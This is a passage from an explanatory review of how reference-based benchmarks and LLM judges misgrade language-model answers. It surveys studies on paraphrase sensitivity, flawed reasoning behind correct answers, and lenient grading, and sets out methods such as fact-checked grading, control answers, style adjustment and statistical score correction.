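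Distracting text still causes errors in newer models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red-herring passage. The passage lowered the probability of a correct answer from 0.622 to 0.491 but did not change the form of the response. The tasks were otherwise the same, so a lack of economic knowledge cannot explain the drop. The drop suggests that the models misjudged what was relevant or reasoned badly from it. This holds only if the passage is irrelevant. If a careful economist would also change the answer after reading it, the modified task is flawed.

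### Newly taught facts in new questions

It is easier to tell memory of a question from knowledge of a fact when the researcher has taught the model the fact. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, fine-tuned three OpenAI and two Google models through the companies' commercial services. The training data were short questions and answers of four kinds:

- news from September 2024, after the models' training data ended
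- facts about invented people, such as their weight and occupation
- recent changes to medical guidelines
- invented new names for functions in Scikit-Learn, a popular code library

The researchers trained the models on the same pairs for up to 30 passes, then asked them the training questions again, along with modified versions. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the right answer, so a model did not need to reproduce the exact wording. The table shows each OpenAI model's best result across training lengths.

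| Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: as trained | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News: reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News: date moved to the future | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| People: as trained | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| People: reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| People: yes or no, about one fact | 45% | 54% | 61% |
| People: comparing two people | 30% | 29% | 39% |
| Code: as trained | 100% | 100% | 94% |
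| Code: writing a line of code | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| Medicine: as trained | 96% | 60% | 72% |
| Medicine: patient case | 54% | 36% | 30% |

Recall of the trained pairs was nearly perfect for news, people and code, but not for medicine. GPT-4o would have scored 91% on the invented people if the test had repeated the training questions, but it scored 19% when the questions were reworded.

The rewording results suggest that a model can learn a fact but recall it only when a question is worded in a particular way. One model had learned that the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game was 103 degrees, but it answered 93 when the researchers rephrased the question. For the reworded news questions, Wu and colleagues also replaced the instructions that came with each question, which had demanded an answer of a few words, and removed the formatting used in training. These changes could explain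 some of the drop, though GPT-4o mini still got 98%, so the questions remained answerable. For the invented people, the paper's printed example of a reworded question is identical to the trained one, yet the model's answer changed from 189 pounds to 126. This may be a misprint, but it makes those results harder to interpret.

Moving the date to the future instead tests whether a model declines to answer, which is the correct response to a question about a game that hasn't happened yet. The models mostly gave the old answer, which suggests that the year had little effect on how they responded to a familiar question. Their training had also rewarded a short answer every time and never a refusal. A low score here is therefore good evidence of overfitting (learning the training examples too narrowly), but it shows little about whether the model has learned the original fact.

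The yes-or-no questions required a small inference. For example, a model that had learned that someone weighed 189 pounds had to say whether that person weighed more than 150. Scores after training were about the same as before, when the models had no information about these people (38%, 63% and 57%). Every model scored below 40% on comparisons, both before and after training. Guessing yes or no should get about half right, so the models may often have declined to answer. If so, the scores understate how well they could compare two numbers. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Gemini, a model that could state a new fact could not necessarily reason with it.

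Code is the least convincing case. The new function names were fictional, and at least one of the test questions asked only for a line of working Scikit-Learn code. A model that used the library's real function name would have been marked wrong for code that runs. The patient cases are fairer, because a doctor would want the model to apply the new guideline. One model had learned that routine vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV now starts at 75 for healthy adults, but it used the old threshold of 60 to recommend the vaccine for a healthy 72-year-old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had learned only 60% and 72% of the medical pairs, so their low scores on the patient cases are partly due to not having learned the material.

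The two Google models, from the Gemini 1.5 family, learned almost none of the news or the facts about people (6% at most) and often replied that no such person was known, so their low scores on the modified questions don't show anything about generalisation. All five models date from 2024, and the study used the services' default settings except for the length of training. The study shows that a model can have near-perfect recall but very little usable knowledge, though current models might do much better.

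### Repeated and varied questions

A model may also know the answer and give it only some of the time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions and found that they could be right on some versions of a question and wrong on others. A single test score counts such a question as fully right or fully wrong, depending on which version the benchmark contains.

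A model's results can change between runs even when the wording of the question stays the same, so researchers need to measure this variation before attributing a change to a paraphrase. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered 6,596 paraphrases of GSM8K problems twice with identical settings, always choosing the most probable next word. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally often in each direction. Because each problem had several paraphrases, a larger share of problems was affected. The estimate of how reliably the model could solve a problem changed between runs for 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems. A 2% difference between two phrasings may therefore be variation between runs rather than an effect of the wording.

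*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeats and variants in a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

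Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated run and every variant in a question family, their average fell to 86%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. The gap between succeeding on a family at least once and succeeding every time was 7.6 points for the most consistent model and 80.1 points for the least consistent.

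Some of this fall is expected, because a stricter test gives a model more chances to fail. If passing a family means answering four questions correctly in four runs each, a model needs 16 right answers. A model with 97% accuracy and randomly scattered errors would pass about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is 86%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. They look more like particular weaknesses than random slips, although the top five models succeeded on every family when they had several tries.

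Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting the mugs, accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the weaknesses are mostly not in knowledge. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Some variants may also be harder than the originals, since moving objects can hide one behind another. In that case, a failure on the variant reflects its difficulty, and repeated runs on the original are a better test of consistency.

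Kelly and colleagues also chose the original questions because at least one of five models had gotten each one wrong at least once in four tries. The exam can still show that strong models fail on easy questions and how their failure rates compare, but it greatly overstates how often they would fail on easy questions picked at random.

### Correct answers with faulty working

Many mathematics benchmarks compare only the final number with the reference. By early 2025, leading models matched top human competitors on AIME, an American competition marked this way. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Four former members or finalists of national olympiad teams marked the proofs, with two markers for each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven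 of the models got 2.0 or less.

The most common errors were in logic, including calling a crucial step trivial and leaving it out. Models also tested a pattern on a few small cases and then asserted that it always held, which is often enough to find a number without proving the theorem. Arithmetic was generally good. These failures therefore show weak reasoning more than missing knowledge. The olympiad problems were also harder than those on AIME, so the marking alone does not explain the difference between the scores.

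One error came from the habit of putting a final answer in a box. Reinforcement learning often rewards this, and many models do it even when the problem doesn't call for it. On a problem that asked for every number with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualified, but then put only the number 2 in the box.

AI models have become much better at writing proofs since then. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). By November, Kelly and colleagues could cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, made with the help of AI, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The low scores of 2025 are out of date as a measure of what models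 can prove, but they are still a clear example of how little a benchmark of final answers had revealed about proofs.

Newer models still reach correct answers through faulty working, at least on hard questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of them, and two language models reviewed all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

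| | Sound working | Error in the working |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | 83 |

Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (16%) came with a reasoning error. This number is uncertain because the physicists and the model reviewers agreed on whether the working contained an error in only 79% of cases, compared with 96% for whether the answer was correct. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24.

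Not all 24 answers were lucky. The researchers recorded the first false statement in each solution, even if the model made it while exploring an idea that it later abandoned, and they deliberately did not judge whether the error affected the result. The figures also cannot be used to separate weak knowledge from weak reasoning, since a false step could be a wrong statement about physics or a wrong deduction from a true one. In a trial run, annotators also classified the errors by type, but they put about three quarters of them into two categories, and the researchers dropped the classification.

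The same review found that 16 of the 99 benchmark questions it examined closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. On another question, about metal fatigue, the reference answer used 10 million load cycles where 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Yeadon and colleagues left out some of the faulty questions and corrected the reference for 14 of the 79 they kept. With the original references, the model that matched more often would not always have done better physics.

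*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a much higher estimate, with flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share was highest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles, and reached 84% there for Qwen 2.5 7B. These are small, older models, but the counting method also differs, since a solution counted as flawed if an automatic score rated its reasoning below 0.8. The paper suggests that Qwen may have done worst because its longer explanations had more places to go wrong. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a model is right by luck.

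Reading a model's explanation can also show that an apparent failure of reasoning is a gap in knowledge. *From Small to Large* (2026) prints the explanations that a smaller and a larger Qwen model gave for the same medical exam question. The two are equally fluent, similar in length and laid out in the same way, but they differ on the one fact of anatomy that decides the answer. The smaller model's conclusion followed from its mistaken premise. According to the paper, wrong answers from the models tested typically take this form. A grader that rewarded well-organised explanations would have given both nearly the same mark.

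### Marking the working

Marking full solutions brings back the problem of lenient grading, because a correct final answer can make the working look better than it is. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares the marks that language models and human experts gave to students' solutions. One student used the wrong function, which happened to have the same minimum value as the right one. Under the human marking scheme, the mistake invalidated the rest of the proof, but the language model gave 9 points more than the expert. Another student got the right area without showing several steps the marking scheme required. Gemini filled in the missing algebra itself and gave full marks.

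In *Proof or Bluff?*, the model judges marked proofs far too generously, even though they had the marking scheme and a verified solution. Human markers gave QwQ 1.2 points out of 42, while the judges o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave it 23.8 and 18.8. A third judge, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's own models. These judges date from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models mark proofs.

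A reference solution can also make marking too strict if the marker expects every proof to use the same method. To prevent this, *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well automated judges mark university-level proofs, told its 48 human experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even one unlike the reference. Its marking scale separates a basic logical failure (0.25) from a slip in presentation (0.9). The marking took more than 1,000 hours, so repeating it for every new model would be very difficult.

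*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) used a cheaper check for 382 competition problems. A language model first compares the final answer with the reference, then checks whether each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard result. A solution must pass both stages to count as correct, so a correct final answer with a flawed argument should fail. The researchers compared this check with verdicts from GPT-5.4, a stronger model, on 200 solutions and settled the disagreements by hand. The check was right in 93.5% of cases. But they reviewed only the disagreements, so an error that both models missed, perhaps because the final answer was right, would have counted as a success.

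## Ways to separate wording from correctness

An evaluator who suspects that wording has distorted a comparison can use a better grader, rewrite the answers in a common style before grading them, or correct the scores afterwards. An evaluator who can fine-tune the models can also give them all the same training before the test.

### Grading with outside facts

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* introduced FactForm, a grader for short factual answers, after a pilot study in which exact match led to the wrong choice of confidence rule. A confidence rule gives each answer a probability of being correct. The simplest rule uses the model's stated probability, and others adjust that figure because it is often too high or too low. A system can then withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Researchers compare rules by the Brier score, which is the average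 squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

In the pilot, two models answered 300 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The researchers used exact-match labels to fit several rules and choose the best, then tested the chosen rules on 141 other answers that people had marked right or wrong. The chosen rules beat the models' stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points when the answers were graded by exact match, but were 0.103 points worse when the same answers were graded by people (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). At a threshold of 0.8, the rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones per 100 answers than stated confidence would have. The rules were 0.017 points worse on 255 new questions, with an interval that included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

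A short derivation explains the reversal. Let *p*_a and *p*_b be the confidence that rules a and b give to an answer, *s* the grader's score and *Y* the human label. For any label ℓ, the difference between the rules' squared errors is

(*p*_a − ℓ)² − (*p*_b − ℓ)² = *p*_a² − *p*_b² − 2ℓ(*p*_a − *p*_b)

Replacing *Y* with *s* leaves the first two terms alone, so the comparison shifts by

−2(*p*_a − *p*_b)(*s* − *Y*)

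averaged over all the answers. A negative shift favours rule a. For one correct answer in the pilot, a fitted rule gave a confidence of 0.72 and the model had stated 1.00. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so *s* − *Y* was −1 and the shift was −0.56, in favour of the fitted rule.

If two rules give an answer the same confidence, a grading error on that answer doesn't affect the comparison between them. Exact match distorted the comparison so much because all 48 of its errors were rejections of correct answers, and the chosen rules tended to give those answers low confidence. The total shift of 0.342 implies that the chosen rules' confidence in those 48 answers averaged about 0.50 below the stated confidence.

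An LLM judge that sees only the references can have the same problem. During development, the researchers found 26 correct answers that reference-based labels had marked wrong. Judges with only the references gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Answers that did match a reference were rarely wrong. FactForm therefore accepts a reference match and relies on outside facts only when there isn't one:

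1. A language model sees the question, but not the answer, and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A program keeps about 4,000 characters of relevant text.
2. The model summarises the facts in a short note, or records that the text does not settle the question.
3. A judge receives the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a form by choosing from fixed options.
4. A program converts the completed form into a score.

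Because the search uses only the question, a wrong answer cannot steer it towards pages that seem to support that answer. One note also serves every system's answer to the question. These are the scores:

| What the judge records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, with none chosen | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference, or is consistent with it and more specific | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
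| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Gives only some of the items requested, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, note silent, judge believes it is correct | 0.75 |
| The same, but the judge is unsure | 0.5 |
| The same, but the judge believes it is incorrect | 0 |

If the answer also contains a false statement about what the question asks, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% the resulting score and 10% the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

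On the treaty question, "1951" should count as a reference match, because the form requires only as much precision as the question does. "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1957" should count as a different answer, and a note giving the right year would reduce its score to 0 before the judge's estimate is considered.

The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers from five systems. After scoring them all, they had people look up the facts for 400, including every answer on which FactForm disagreed with an LLM judge, and weighted the results to represent the full set. The table gives the errors on the 384 answers that people could mark as right or wrong. Strict error is 1 − *c* and lenient error is *f*, with *c* and *f* as in the score formula, and balanced error is their mean. Containment checks for a reference answer anywhere in the system's answer, and PEDANTS is a classifier based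 on the marking rules of quiz competitions.

| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
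| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

BEM and PEDANTS recover most of the correct answers that exact match rejects, but they give wrong answers on average at least a third of full credit. In the score formula, *c* − *f* equals 1 minus twice the balanced error. If a grader treats two systems alike, a true lead of 10 points therefore shows up as about 8.5 points with FactForm, 7.8 with the yes-or-no judge, 5.2 with PEDANTS and 1.7 with exact match.

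FactForm did better than the yes-or-no judge only where grading was too strict, so it mainly helps with correct answers that the references miss. It gave wrong answers more credit than the yes-or-no judge did. On answers that the original reference-based labels had marked correct, the yes-or-no judge was more accurate (0.192 against 0.244). The test did not separately examine wrong answers phrased like the reference.

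Without the factual note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, so most of its lead over the yes-or-no judge did not depend on retrieval. In that version, the judge could use its own knowledge when an answer did not match. This helps when a reference is out of date, but it also makes the score depend on what the judge knows.

FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer with two runs, compared with $0.0008 for an ordinary LLM judge. The main results used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, but with GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than that of the other LLM judges. The evidence covers short factual answers in English and does not yet show that FactForm leads to better decisions. On the one set of answers not used in its development, selecting a confidence rule by FactForm's grades gave the same slightly inferior rule as six of the eight other graders.

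### Marking individual facts

A paragraph-length answer can be partly right, so many evaluators grade its claims one by one. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, built a version of this method that does not need a reference answer. A program retrieves documents about the question, and a language model extracts a list of short facts from them. The model also splits the answer being graded into claims. Precision is the share of those claims that the documents support, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the answer covers.

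Recall and precision are both necessary because a system can raise its recall by writing more. On a set of broad factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every listed fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini had slightly higher recall (44.4% against 42.6%) but much lower precision (28.6% against 38.6%). Ranking by recall alone would have put Gemini first, but GPT-4o-mini had the higher F1 (36.8 against 30.4).

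These percentages also depend on which pages the search retrieves. In every dataset, the most common verdict was that the documents neither supported nor contradicted the claim. On biographies, no model had a precision above 14.1%. Some of the unsupported claims were probably true but not mentioned in the retrieved pages, so a low precision here is weak evidence that an answer is false.

An answer that gets only the crucial claim wrong can still score well under claim-level marking, and *Beyond Precision* offers a partial remedy. A judge rates each listed fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the program combines them into an importance weight, and

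weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all the facts

Suppose there are ten facts about the treaty and an answer gets only the year wrong. Ordinary recall is 0.90. If the year has a weight of 1 and the other nine facts have a weight of 0.25 each, weighted recall is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. That is still high for an answer that gets wrong the one thing the question asked. The weights also do not apply to precision, where the false year still counts as one wrong claim out of ten.

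A rubric, which is a list written in advance of what an answer must contain or avoid, can deal with this by making the year a condition for any credit. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave its judge a list of reasons for rejecting an answer to each of the harder questions. There is some evidence that specific criteria improve marking. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that takes separate criteria for precision and recall from the reference answer. On legal questions, the method's scores correlated with expert judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score.

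The main drawback of rubrics is that someone has to write one for every question. A rubric can also carry over the reference answer's conventions. If someone turns each sentence of a MedQuAD answer into a criterion, "advises the reader to see a doctor" may become a requirement, and the rubric will still reward the website's usual phrasing.

### Control answers with known scores

An evaluator can test a grader by giving it answers whose proper score is already known. Zubaer and colleagues did this for GPBam, a benchmark of 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law. A model has to write a complete legal opinion on each case. The reference solutions average 7,080 words and follow strict conventions of structure and style, so a model has plenty of standard phrasing to imitate. Three LLM judges compare each opinion with the reference solution, and the opinion receives the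 median of their scores.

For each case, the researchers also submitted the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a copy of the case's facts. The reference solution scored 100 on all 81 cases and the other two scored 0. The solution to a different case has the right register and structure and cites many statutes, so its score of 0 shows that the judges gave no credit for these features alone. ROUGE-L failed a similar test on ELI5, where a random Reddit answer outscored a human-written reference.

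This is an easy test, as Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge. A judge with the reference solution needs no legal knowledge to notice that an answer is about another case. A judge that passes may still give extra credit for legal style when an opinion discusses the right case but applies the wrong rule. Two harder controls would test for this more directly. The reference solution with its decisive point changed should score low, and the original solution in different words should still score high.

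*Chronologic* used more difficult controls. The benchmark asks models to answer as a writer from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930 would. On its 520 simpler questions, a Claude judge compares the model's answer with a true one, without knowing which is which. To measure the judge's errors, Underwood and colleagues gave it some pairs with one answer they knew to be wrong and others with two right answers. It failed to reject 2.7% of the wrong answers, and they estimate it would reject 4.2% of valid ones. The 2.7% figure somewhat understates the judge's error rate, because they had already moved questions with a failure rate above 25% to a different scoring method.

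An evaluator can also estimate how much of an overlap score comes from stock phrasing by scoring answers against the references for other questions. In the earlier example of two medical systems, D reproduced the references' standard advice and averaged 0.50, while E wrote in its own style and averaged 0.26, although E was right more often. Against mismatched references, D would still score about 0.40 from the stock phrases, and E about 0.10. Subtracting these scores from the original averages leaves 0.10 for D and 0.16 for E, which correctly ranks E higher.

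The subtraction works because *S* − *f* equals *q*(*c* − *f*), and *c* − *f* is 0.20 for both systems. In practice, a wrong answer usually shares some topic words with its own reference, so the mismatched score tends to underestimate *f*. But computing the mismatched score requires no human marking, and a large difference between two systems' mismatched scores is a clear warning that wording may be affecting the comparison.

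Zubaer and colleagues used the same idea to look for memorised solutions. The longest run of words that a model's opinion shared with the reference solution for the same case had a median length of 7 words. The median was 5 for the control, which used solutions to other cases because they share the conventions of the genre. Only five opinions had a run at least 20 words longer than the control, and in all five the shared text was quoted from a source such as a statute. Without the control, some of the shared legal phrasing could have been mistaken for memorisation.

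### Giving answers the same style

An evaluator can reduce the differences in style in the grader's input instead of changing the grader. Replacing the original reference, unlike adding another one, can lower the score of a wrong answer.

Suppose the reference answer is reworded as "They concluded the agreement in the French capital in 1951". The token F1 of the wrong answer, "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1957", falls from 0.86 to 0.27 because it now shares only the two uses of "in" with the reference. The correct answer "1951" scores 0.22. The wrong answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.61 to 0.05.

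In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell asked linguists to paraphrase reference translations as much as possible. Scoring machine translation systems by their overlap with the paraphrases agreed better with human judgments than scoring them by their overlap with the original references. The benefit may be smaller for questions that depend on a single name or date, because those answers have fewer words that carry meaning than a translation does.

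A language model can also rewrite the answers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, needed pairs of answers that differed only in substance, because they wanted to measure how surprising a model found each answer's content rather than its phrasing. Their method, which they call style fusion, has three steps:

1. The model under study answers the question in its usual style.
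2. GPT-4.1 takes a right and a wrong answer from the dataset and rewrites both in that style. The two versions must be identical except for the words that carry the answer, which GPT-4.1 marks with tags.
3. A program measures how probable the model finds the tagged words.

The rewriting step could also produce the test answers for the missing experiment on whether LLM judges are more lenient towards errors worded like the reference answer. In a real evaluation, a model could rewrite all the systems' answers in one style before grading.

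Rewriting an answer can change its content. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the wrong version defines an "intrinsically permissible" action as one that is permissible only because of its effects, but keeps the phrase "regardless of its consequences" from the model's original answer. This contradiction could help a judge reject the wrong version. Zhou and colleagues had instructed GPT-4.1 to remove anything that gave the answer away, but they say there were too many outputs to check by hand.

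When a model rewrites real answers, it might also correct a wrong date or drop an expression of doubt. People therefore need to compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals, claim by claim. The sample should include many wrong answers, because an unnoticed correction would hide an error that the evaluation should count.

### Adjusting for length and format

Statistical adjustment does not change the answers but estimates how they would have compared if they had been alike in style. It is most common where people or LLM judges choose between two answers without a reference answer. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a regression to estimate how often a judge would prefer a model's answers to a baseline's if both were the same length.

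Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, applied a similar adjustment to its rankings in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). An ordinary arena ranking gives each model a strength β and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B are β_A − β_B. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is a difference in a feature such as length, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote. Ranking the models by β compares them with style held equal. According to Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

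*RSI Arena* (2026) notes that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. It controls for length and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. *RSI Arena* estimated the same effects from its own votes and got a length coefficient of 0.17 in one stage and 0.39 in another, compared with the 0.25 that the leaderboard published in 2024. The intervals are wide, but evaluators should probably estimate these effects from their own data instead of reusing published coefficients.

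Adjusting rankings for style may not make them more accurate. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from a French government arena with 116 models, adjusting for formatting, length, readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. Yet comparisons with other benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. The paper recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

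Style and quality are hard to separate in this kind of data. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case adjusting for length removes a real advantage. The style features also overlap with each other. The estimated effects of headings and lists each fell by about 60% when Zilinskas and colleagues included the other formatting features. And because each model has its own β, the regression estimates the effect of style mainly from differences between answers by the same model. Using this estimate to adjust for the larger differences between models assumes that the effect is the same.

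An evaluator could apply the same kind of regression to scores from a reference-based benchmark. Similarity to the question's own reference is a bad choice of feature, because correct answers resemble the reference partly by being correct. Length, format and similarity to other questions' references are safer, since they depend less on whether the answer is right.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

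An evaluator can estimate *c* and *f* from a sample of human marks, then correct a raw score *S* to *q* = (*S* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 had a match rate of 0.871 and a false-match rate of 0.032. At those rates, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is about 20%, and the correction changed raw rates near 20% by less than a percentage point. The correction matters more when matches are rare. A raw rate of 6% becomes 3.3%, because about half of the apparent matches are false.

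To compare systems, the evaluator needs separate error rates for each one. In the earlier example, systems A and B scored 54 and 45, with match rates of 0.90 and 0.60 and no false matches. Using their average match rate of 0.75 for both gives corrected scores of 72 and 60, which wrongly keeps A ahead and widens its lead from 9 points to 12. A shared correction cannot change the order because it applies the same increasing function to both scores. Separate match rates give the true accuracies, 60 for A and 75 for B.

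Fiedler found the same failure in real data. These are the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The true lead was 4.8.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
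| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The shared correction made the error much worse. Using separate rates removed the false certainty but gave intervals too wide to be useful. The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so *c* − *f* was close to zero, and dividing by it magnified the sampling error.

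PPI++ is a different kind of correction that starts from the human marks. It takes a system's average human mark on the sample and adds

λ × (judge's average on the full benchmark − judge's average on the sample)

PPI++ sets λ, the weight given to the judge's scores, to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight. On biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. On mathematics, where the models were nearly tied, its estimates were within about a point of the truth.

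The correction also needs a fair number of human-marked answers. Lee and colleagues calculate that with a match rate of 0.9, a false-match rate of 0.3 and a raw score of 30%, an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 marked answers, even if the benchmark is very large. They suggest marking about ten right and ten wrong answers first, then concentrating on whichever kind adds more uncertainty. Too few marks can produce impossible corrected rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one catalogue had only three human labels for estimating one of the error rates, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

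Sometimes the human marks give a better estimate on their own. Suppose people mark randomly chosen answers from each system until they find 100 correct ones, which takes about 167 answers from A and 133 from B. If we ignore the uncertainty in the raw scores, the correction estimates A's accuracy to within about 4 points and B's to within about 12. The share of marked answers that are correct estimates each system's accuracy to within about 7 points. The evaluator would do better to report the human marks alone for B, whose wording the grader often rejects.

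### When style is part of the answer

All these methods assume that an evaluator can tell wording and substance apart. Underwood and colleagues object that "style is often part of substance". Their example is the question of what makes blood flow through the body. A medical textbook from 1888 says, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." In a modern language model's answer, the "primary driver" is the heart's contraction and relaxation. The two sentences seem to agree, but only the first implies that there is a single cause.

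This is a good objection to rewriting answers in a common style, which could easily erase the difference between "the real cause" and "the primary driver". It is a weaker objection to marking each fact separately, because a choice of words that changes what a reader would conclude also changes the claim, and a careful marker can record that. The same reasoning applies to the engineering course in which students needed particular notation, and to questions that ask for a technical term. It doesn't justify extra credit for a stock opening phrase or a bulleted list that leaves every claim unchanged.

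*Chronologic* itself scores style and substance separately, although Underwood and colleagues describe them as overlapping circles. Two small models trained for the purpose assess whether an answer sounds like its period and whether it sounds like a human author. LLM judges assess whether the content is right for the context. The results for GPT-4.1, before and after fine-tuning, show why the separation is useful:

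| Score out of 100 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like the right date | 65.8 | 98.9 |
| Sounds like a human author | 11.9 | 88.4 |
| Filling in missing text | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| Knowledge and inference | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| Writing new passages | 44.0 | 53.8 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the style but lowered the content scores on the two kinds of question that most often have one right answer. The content score for new passages rose, perhaps because sounding right for the period is part of that task or because the better style influenced the judge. An average of all five rows would have shown a large improvement and hidden the losses. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the human-author score much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it.

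### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator comparing two or more systems on a reference-based benchmark could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before looking at any scores, write down what makes an answer correct and which features of format or vocabulary the task really requires. State those requirements in the prompt.
2. Save every system's full output. Score it with the benchmark's usual method and with a more tolerant one, such as an LLM judge that checks facts. If the ranking changes, find out which answers caused the change.
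3. Test both graders on control answers: the reference in different words, the reference with its decisive fact changed, and the reference for another question. Replace any grader that accepts the second or third kind, or often rejects the first.
4. Choose a random sample of questions and have people mark every system's answers to them, without seeing the system's name or the grader's verdict. In the example of A and B, about 150 answers per system were only just enough to confirm a 15-point difference.
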